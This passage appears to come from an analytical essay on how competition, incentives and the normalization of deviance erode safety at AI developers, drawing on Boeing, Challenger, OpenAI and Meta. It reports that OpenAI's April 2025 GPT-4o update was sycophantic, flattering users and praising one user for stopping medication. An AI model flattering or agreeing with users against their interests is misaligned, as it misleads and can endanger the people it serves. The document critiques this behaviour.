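Self-assessment can fail even when a regulator makes the final decision. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Barkett and colleagues trace the design to competition with Airbus, which had announced a new version of its A320. Boeing modified the existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators.

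The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. At first, MCAS was meant to act only in rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could make it act wrongly. Each change was assessed as acceptable.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had to certify the aircraft, but Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf did much of the safety analysis. According to a congressional investigation, FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers when they raised concerns about the certification. Barkett and colleagues argue that decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of checking its work.

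Boeing therefore did much of the testing and judging, but the regulator could still refuse to certify the aircraft. AI developers have more freedom, since most of their decisions don't need approval from an outside body. The comparison also suggests that creating such a body may not be enough. If developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models, a regulator may have to rely on the developers' analysis, as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

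One disaster after decades of mostly successful cooperation does not show how often such arrangements fail. Boeing also knew far more about how a 737 could fail than any developer knows about its next model. This lack of knowledge makes it harder for an AI developer to judge its own work reliably, but it would make an outside regulator's task harder too.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Several developers have made their promises depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The company promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised not to increase the overall risk "meaningfully", and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

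OpenAI argues that a careless rival would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. That is true, but several companies can use the same argument. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 5%, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each can argue that it has barely changed the total, yet together they have added two percentage points, twice the original risk. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival limits the damage, but it requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

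Anthropic changed its policy more openly on February 24, 2026. The old version implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. The new version removed this commitment and moved some demanding measures, such as protecting models from theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

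Anthropic said it revised its policy because its thresholds had proved much harder to measure than it expected, government action on safety had been slow, and no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

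Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still thought the revision made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company may attract much less public criticism for releasing a model after publishing a report that admits high risk than for breaking a promise to pause. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without the added transparency.

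The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached specified dangers. Seven outside experts used public documents and a survey to grade nine companies, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and several members of its panel share its concerns. Their views probably affected the grades, but anyone can check whether a pledge changed by comparing its old and new texts. The finding fits Anthropic well, but OpenAI's case is less clear. OpenAI had added the clause about rivals, but its 2025 framework still required a halt at the Critical level, and the company paused some training a month after the index came out.

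Some revisions have also made frameworks stricter, though a company can tighten some rules while loosening others. The same index credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company, but urged it to restore its earlier position on pausing.

### Learning or erosion

A developer may weaken a rule because its standards are slipping, or because it has learned that a threshold was badly drawn or a safeguard did not work. Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference but have not yet carried it out. If companies are learning, they expect revisions to follow new information about safety and thresholds to become more precise or stricter. If standards are eroding, they expect revisions to follow competitors' moves, language to become more permissive, and clauses about rivals to become more entrenched.

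Two dated revisions show how this might work:

| | Anthropic, February 24, 2026 | OpenAI, August 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What came before | Unclear test results, slow government action and rivals that had not made matching commitments | The break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| What changed | No commitment to pause and more measures that depend on rivals, but also regular risk reports | More monitoring, earlier safeguards and a pause in some training, with a new framework still in preparation |
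| What the test suggests | Mostly erosion, with some learning | Mostly learning |

The OpenAI case is easier to interpret because OpenAI tightened its rules, while competition would normally push a company to loosen them. But a company might also tighten its rules to calm the public or avoid a lawsuit after an embarrassing accident. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but agreed that the incident had made the work more urgent.

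Anthropic's revision is harder to classify. The company learned something about safety when it discovered that its thresholds were ambiguous. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous could equally have justified a stricter rule, and Anthropic's worry about falling behind helps to explain why it chose a looser one.

Dates are also weak evidence when the industry moves this fast. If rivals make important announcements at random times, twice a month on average, there is an 86% chance that at least one will fall in the 30 days before any given revision. Even a company that ignored its rivals would therefore usually appear to be following them. A company may also have started work on a revision months before publishing it.

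One clause of Anthropic's safety policy has given competitors' behaviour more influence over the company's own precautions with each new version. The first version, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In the third, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and adds stronger measures only if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Barkett and colleagues expect this pattern when safety rules erode, and it is better evidence of erosion than the date of any one revision. However, the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had correctly learned that acting alone was impractical.

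### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. A developer that ignores its own framework may therefore be breaking the law. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law lets each developer set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

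New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above that revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

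In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, which makes it harder for them to stay vague about future dangers. The code also asks them to promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions about risk and are independent enough to assess it fairly. Each company largely chooses how to do this.

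These laws make it riskier for a developer to break its promises, but they mostly let it decide how much to promise. They could discourage ambitious commitments, since a company that promises more has more promises it could break. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Companies have practical reasons to separate the documents, such as differences between legal definitions and their own, but doing so could leave the most demanding promises outside the text that regulators enforce.

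Developers also try to influence what the law will require. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed international technical standards for measuring capabilities, assessing safeguards and reporting incidents. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), governments would decide whether to make these standards law, and OpenAI did not intend them as a system of licences, compulsory tests before release or official approval of models. The proposal would spread knowledge about testing but let each developer decide whether to release a model.

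OpenAI's later proposal, which appeared hours after Anthropic's chief executive presented his own ideas for legislation, was more demanding. Whenever a model was about to pass an agreed capability threshold, the burden would be on the company to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argued that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, but it did not say how they would be enforced or what role governments would play.

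What companies propose in public may differ from what they support when lawmakers draft a bill. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' positions on legislation. However, the evidence for the index ended in June, before OpenAI's two proposals. Williams and Freund made a related criticism of Anthropic, arguing that if it could not be careful alone, it should have been pushing harder for rules that bind everyone.

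A developer can sincerely want common rules and still prefer the ones that are cheapest for it to follow. Lawmakers without their own experts may find it hard to tell when a proposed rule favours the developer, especially in technical details such as which test defines a threshold.

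## Rewards, deadlines and measured targets inside the company

Safety rules work only if employees apply them, and those employees also have launch dates and growth targets to meet. An engineer who never speaks to an investor or a rival can still feel pressure from them, because the company's leaders pass it on through the goals they set, the projects they fund and the work they reward.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that this was controversial among staff who cared more about impressive research. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure. That October, the head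 of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Competition also affects who gets staff and computing power. In December 2025, as Google gained ground, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved resources to ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that work on AI agents and advertising would have to wait. Executives also kept to the release date of the next model, GPT-5.2, though some employees wanted more time to improve it, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. By August 2026 Anthropic's reported revenue had overtaken OpenAI's, and OpenAI was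 winding down side projects such as its video app, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Such a push can reduce safety work even if nobody intends it, because safety tests need the same engineers and computers as the product.

Equity gives staff a stake in the company's growth. If an employee owns shares worth $1 million and a successful launch raises the company's value by 2%, the employee gains $20,000. Harm to users, however, lowers the share price only if customers, courts or regulators make the company pay for it. A single engineer can rarely change the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so shares probably influence the executives who approve a launch more than the engineer who decides whether to run another test. Shares can also encourage caution in people who can't sell for years and fear a scandal before then.

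Promotion may matter more to ordinary staff. Managers can take credit for launching a product on time much more easily than for preventing an accident. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies set goals that reward releases and growth but don't give safety reviewers a veto. They rely more on analogies with past disasters than on measurements of how AI companies reward people.

### The multi-task model

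Economists had long analysed performance pay as a way to make people work harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that performance pay also affects how people divide their attention when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

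In an AI developer, the measured task might be releasing quickly and the unmeasured one safety checking. A team puts effort t₁ into speed and t₂ into checking. The company observes only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random noise, and pays the team

w = αx + β,

where α is the reward for each unit of measured speed and β is a fixed salary. The effort costs the team C(t₁, t₂), which stands for tiredness, boredom and lost free time. The team therefore chooses t₁ and t₂ to make αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂) as large as possible. It works on speed until one more unit would cost it α, and on checking until one more unit would cost it anything at all. It may still do a good deal of checking, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like some work for its own sake.

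If the two tasks compete for the same hours, a higher α draws effort away from checking. Let v₁ and v₂ be what an extra unit of speed and of checking are worth to the company, and let k be the checking that the team gives up for each extra unit of speed. Leaving risk aside, the best reward is

α = v₁ − k·v₂.

The company should set the reward for speed at the value of the extra speed minus the value of the checking lost to it. The reward should be lower still if the measure of speed is noisy and staff dislike uncertain pay.

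For example, suppose a team with no bonus spends four days of each fortnight on getting a release out and four on checking it, and that

C = ½(t₁ − 4)² + ½(t₂ − 4)² + ½(t₁ − 4)(t₂ − 4).

The team then chooses t₁ = 4 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2α/3, so for each extra day it spends on speed, it spends half a day less on checking. Let a day spent on speed be worth 3 to the company. The last three columns below show the total value of the team's work, minus C, depending on how much a day of checking is worth.

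| Bonus α | Days on speed | Days on checking | Checking worth 0 a day | Checking worth 3 a day | Checking worth 6 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 16.5 | 25.5 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 24 | 30 |

A company that counts only speed will choose a bonus of 3. If a day of checking is worth 6, this bonus lowers the value of the team's work from 36 to 30. The loss is hard to notice because measured speed doubles and the team works ten days instead of eight.

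Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a team that can move its time freely between a measured and an unmeasured task, and whose work is worthless if it neglects the unmeasured one. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then draws all the effort to it, so the company does best to pay a fixed wage. Sometimes, though, work on one task also helps the other. Better automated tests might make both releasing and checking easier, and then rewarding speed could also improve safety.

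Some evidence from other industries fits the model. Studies that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite found that electronics firms tended to use salaried sales staff instead of independent agents where they had trouble measuring individual sales. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit bonus, while franchisees kept at least 90% of sales. These findings concern how firms set pay, so they support the model's logic but don't show how much safety work suffers in practice.

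One remedy is to give measurable tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, so that no one has to choose between them. At an AI developer, a separate group would check the systems and get no reward for launching them. This helps only if the people who decide whether to launch have to take the group's findings seriously.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a team called Model Behavior was responsible for the chatbot's tone and tried out new versions before launch.

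OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A week after the launch, OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It concluded that the new score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had probably combined to make the model sycophantic. A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them even when this is inaccurate or against their interests. The changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Like the bonus in the example, the new score rewarded something measurable and drew the model away from something OpenAI measured less well.

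Some OpenAI employees had already warned that relying too much on users' preferences could make a model unsafe, according to the article that Low reposted. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, already contained an instruction not to be sycophantic.

Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then offered these to a small number of users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers from a version known as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

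The Model Behavior team thought HH was off because it prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts may be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection.

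None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made their work part of the launch process. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch the update, which reached all users on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the chatbot praised one user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update completely, which took about 24 hours.

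OpenAI framed the choice in a way that put the burden of proof on the testers. They had to justify stopping a launch with only an impression to set against several favourable numbers. If the burden had been on the people who wanted to launch, they would have had to find out what felt wrong and show that it was harmless, which might have taken a few days. Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the testers' judgement.

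The numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model on what users liked, then ran a trial to see whether users liked it. Flattery pleases people, so a flattering model could do well in both training and the trial, and a larger trial with the same measures would probably have given the same result. The testers' impression was the only evidence that did not depend on whether users liked the model.

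OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. The decision was probably also unsafe judged by what the company could easily have found out, because it knew about sycophancy, its own testers had noticed something wrong, and a rival had already shown how to test for it. The main doubt is how informative the testers' reaction was. If they found something slightly off in most updates, including harmless ones, managers had less reason to hold this one back.

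Georgetown Law describes the decision as part of a longer decline, citing the departure of many safety researchers during the previous year and a cut in testing time reported two weeks before the launch. These changes may have contributed, since a larger safety staff might have built a sycophancy test sooner. But running the existing launch tests for longer would not have helped much, because none of them measured sycophancy.

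### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B test results looked good. This gives testers' judgement more weight relative to those results. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and consider an early trial phase for volunteers. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also listed who authorised the launch as an open question.

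Later reporting showed that the withdrawal only partly solved the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, and Altman's remarks suggested that it was also too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Heavy use was a doubtful sign that ChatGPT was helping people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. A target for daily use can therefore count some of the worst-off users as successes. The finding does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take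 breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, that some colleagues thought the study too small, and that the idea lapsed for months.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't show how much harm the April launch caused, because HH was available for only a few days and the cases also involved other versions. OpenAI and some experts also think it is still unclear to what extent chatbots cause such crises.

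In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less flattering. Outside psychiatrists judged it better at recognising mental health problems, but many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The October target for daily users followed, and in his "code red" memo in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep such signals from having too much influence and balanced them with expert review. The company was still under the pressure that had favoured HH, but by then it had a test for flattery.

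### Meta's chatbot rules

In a formal review, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, approved unsafe rules for its chatbots. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported for Reuters that an internal document of more than 200 pages on acceptable chatbot behaviour allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to a second report by Horwitz, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about the passages on children, the company removed them and said they had been erroneous.

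The document defined which behaviour was acceptable, not which was ideal. For example, it allowed a chatbot to give absurd advice about cancer "because there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Under such rules, a behaviour remains acceptable until someone successfully argues for banning it. Adding more reviewers may not help if they all assume that behaviour is acceptable by default.

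Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

Court documents later showed that safety staff had objected in writing to parts of Meta's plans. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that in January 2024 the head of child safety policy opposed letting adults create romantic companions that were supposedly under 18. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. According to another message, Zuckerberg did want to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Meta accused New Mexico's attorney general, who had obtained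 the documents for a lawsuit, of selecting them misleadingly. The documents are strong evidence that staff objected, but weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because they include nothing he wrote.

Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, saying it was preparing a new version for them, but Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) noted that the New Mexico trial was about to begin. In March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to TechCentral's *Jury finds Meta enabled child exploitation*, the case was about the safety of Meta's social platforms, so the verdict did not settle the dispute over the chatbots.

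A sycophancy test might have stopped OpenAI's update. Better measurement was less likely to solve Meta's problem, because the rule was explicit and safety staff had already described closely related dangers.

### Similar incentives, different choices

Incentives can explain why both companies erred towards chatbots that keep people talking, but they explain less well why companies under similar pressure choose differently. Anthropic also competes for customers and investors, yet it had a sycophancy test about three years before OpenAI made such a test part of its launches. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic earns a larger share of its revenue than OpenAI does from businesses, which have less use for a flattering companion.

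In 2020, some OpenAI staff grew worried about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide chatbot friends, after users became dependent on their companions. Others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By late 2025, OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and much stronger competition, and it planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, as its incentives would predict.

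OpenAI made other decisions that went against these incentives. It released GPT-5, which was less warm, while it was trying to attract users, and it retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests. Fortune (2026) put GPT-4o's remaining daily users at about 100,000, or 0.1% of the total, so retiring it probably did the company little harm. The release of GPT-5 is the better counterexample, though by then OpenAI was also under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity.

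People inside the same company also disagreed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, presumably stood to gain from the company's growth like other executives, yet he wrote that its approach to sexualised companions was unwise. Incentives make some choices more likely, but decisions also depend on what individuals believe and who has the authority to make them.

### The case for releasing early

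In its post-mortem, OpenAI also defends learning from use. It argues that tests won't catch everything, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. The statistical argument is sound, although some critics reject trial and error as a general approach to safety. If a fault appears in 1 conversation in 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing it. A day with 100 million conversations would produce about 1,000 examples. Waiting also exposes users to more risk if the new version is safer than the one it replaces.

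Each of those 1,000 examples involves a real user, but a smaller release can reduce the number affected. Half a million conversations with volunteers would have a better than 99% chance of including the fault at least once. Someone must still recognise it as a fault, however. The April update passed its A/B test because OpenAI was measuring what users liked.

Early release therefore works best for faults that users notice and dislike, and that the company can quickly reverse. HH's flattery was so crude that users complained at once. GG's was milder and lasted much longer, partly because users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it. Users can also grow attached to a fault. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, one user told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off" a friend.

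## How departures from safety standards become normal

When people depart from a safety standard and nobody complains and nothing bad follows, they can gradually come to see the departure as normal. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied why NASA, the US space agency, launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

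### The Challenger launch

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments, with rubber seals called O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. Boosters had repeatedly come back damaged from earlier flights, and each time the engineers and managers responsible for them had recommended flying again. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), reconstructed their decisions from 1977 onwards, using interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents. The decisions tended to follow the same steps:

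1. A booster came back with damage that the engineers had not predicted, and they treated it as an increased risk.
2. They looked for the cause, found one that seemed peculiar to that flight, and fixed it.
3. Tests and calculations persuaded them that the boosters could tolerate the damage, so they classified the risk as acceptable.
4. The next flights returned safely, often with no booster damage at all.
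5. When new damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted.

The engineers had predicted no damage, but by the fifth step they were no longer comparing the boosters with that prediction. Small allowances can compound quickly. If every review accepts 20% more damage than the one before, the limit grows about sixfold in ten reviews, although no single review looks reckless.

Vaughan gives several reasons why the engineers did not see a trend. They expected some damage because the shuttle was a new design that had to survive repeated use. The damage was also irregular. If it had appeared on every flight, or had grown suddenly, it would have been a much stronger warning.

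NASA was also under financial pressure, because it had won Congress's support for the shuttle by promising a "space bus" that would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites. The engineers knew that the boosters worked but did not fully understand why, and they had growing doubts. To find out, NASA would have had to halt flights for a long time, and concern about cost and schedule discouraged this. The engineers also followed every required procedure, which reassured them that their conclusions were right.

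On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the exceptionally cold forecast by telephone. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), Thiokol's engineers used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F.

NASA normally expected rigorous numbers from engineers who recommended a launch. The night before the Challenger launch, its managers expected the same rigour from engineers who wanted to stop it. The engineers had set themselves a deadline because costly launch preparations would begin at midnight. They divided up their charts and sent them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the argument against launching. Thiokol's own managers then overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

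The engineers had the data to make their case, although many of them later said that "we didn't have the data to convince NASA". After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers charted temperature against booster damage for all the launches and found a clear link. Nobody had made that chart before the launch. Vaughan argues that NASA should have accepted the experts' intuition as a reason to stop, even though it would have been a poor reason to fly. A mistaken delay would have lost NASA only some time and money, which supports this view. OpenAI's managers faced a similar choice in April 2025, when they weighed testers' impressions of a flattering chatbot against favourable numbers.

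### Calculation and groupthink

Many people first assumed that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives. This fits what sociologists call the amoral calculator model, in which managers break a rule if they judge that the gain outweighs the likely penalty. Vaughan expected to find this too. She had been looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and the presidential commission's report on Challenger seemed to describe one.

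NASA's documents changed her mind. Actions that the commission had called violations turned out to follow NASA's rules. Before each flight, engineers had also presented their assessments of the boosters in formal reviews, where colleagues from outside the team looked for flaws. Managers who knew they were doing wrong would have had good reason to avoid this scrutiny.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. A large fine may deter a calculating manager, but it has little effect on one who believes the decision is safe and within the rules. Vaughan still thinks organisations should hold people responsible for harm, but she argues that a new manager under the same pressures may well make the same decision.

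Some managers make unsafe decisions by deliberate calculation. In the 1970s, the carmaker Ford compared the cost of redesigning its Pinto with the cost of the expected deaths, which it valued at $200,000 each, and continued production. The messages about Meta's chatbots, in which staff described a danger and managers reportedly refused to act, also suggest a deliberate trade-off more than a gradual loss of standards. But careful calculation may be less common than people assume. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found evidence of such calculation in only two.

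The line between the two explanations is also less sharp than Vaughan suggests. Engineers who have doubts but keep flying, partly because tests would be slow and expensive, are trading some safety for speed. They may not see it that way and may badly underestimate the danger, but the schedule still affects their decisions.

Another early explanation was groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a group's tendency to put harmony ahead of scrutiny. As Astronomy magazine recounts, social scientists found several of Janis's symptoms in the Challenger decision. NASA's staff were overconfident because they had never lost anyone in flight, and the engineers who objected worked for an outside firm. Groupthink remained the dominant explanation until Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch.

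Groupthink may help explain why some people on the call kept useful information to themselves. But it fits the rest of the discussion poorly, because NASA's managers challenged the engineers unusually harshly. Groupthink during one call also doesn't explain why NASA had accepted damaged boosters for years.

### What a clean record proves

Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing a crew, but that is weak evidence of safety.

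Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, and that one flight does not affect another. The chance of n flights without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often look for the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

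p ≈ 3/n.

After 24 safe shuttle flights, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was 11.7%. Dividing three by the number of flights gives a close approximation, 12.5%. NASA's record was therefore compatible with a disaster every eight or nine flights. The true risk could have been much lower, but NASA could not have established that from the record alone. Even if 1 flight in 35 ended in disaster, NASA would have had about an even chance of completing 24 flights safely. It would have needed about 300 safe flights to bring the bound down to 1%.

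NASA's engineers relied on tests and calculations as well as the number of safe flights. But past flights were evidence about the next one only if conditions were similar, and NASA had never launched a shuttle in weather as cold as it was that morning.

AI developers have this problem with every new model. Suppose a developer has released ten models without a disaster. If each carried the same risk, the exact upper bound would be 26% per model. Now suppose instead that the risk doubles with each release, because the models become more capable and people give them more access. If p is the risk of the tenth model, the bound comes from

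(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/4) … (1 − p/512) = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 86%. The clean record sets no limit at all on the eleventh model's risk. Nobody knows whether risk really doubles in this way, but a developer that relies on its record is assuming that it does not.

A developer can count conversations instead of models. A million conversations without a particular fault bring the upper bound on its rate down to 3 in a million. This is strong evidence about ordinary use of that model, but much weaker evidence about the next model or about an attacker who keeps trying until something works. A change of setting can also make a good record misleading. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing cited a system's success in a military tanker as evidence that it would be safe in the 737 MAX, where it worked differently.

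### Near misses

Counting only disasters also ignores useful information. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a design is fragile. A sound design would suffer visible damage on 5% of flights and never fail completely, while a fragile one would suffer visible damage on 40% and fail completely on another 10%.

A flight then returns safely but with damage. An engineer who counts only the safe return as the result should lower the estimated probability that the design is fragile from 10% to 9%, while one who also counts the damage should raise it to 47%.

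Experiments suggest that people often find near misses reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, and they tended to rate the near miss as a success. This resembles the outcome bias in the heart operation experiments, except that here the outcome itself contained a warning.

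In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same failure data and also told one group about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and made riskier choices, even though a few near misses gave them little reason to feel safer when they already had the failure data.

Later studies tested the effect with natural disasters. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people took fewer precautions after learning of earlier near misses. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that the effect appeared in both professional risk experts and the general public.

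Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. The pattern held for several hazards, including a hurricane and a storm that threatened an oil rig.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, examined why near misses can make people less cautious. They told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had caused no harm, told others about one with obvious bad consequences, and did not mention an earlier hurricane to the rest. Participants told about the harmless hurricane were the least likely to take precautions. They were no more willing to take risks in general, but they were more optimistic, which explained part of the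 difference in their choices. A team that continues after a near miss may therefore sincerely believe that it is being as careful as before.

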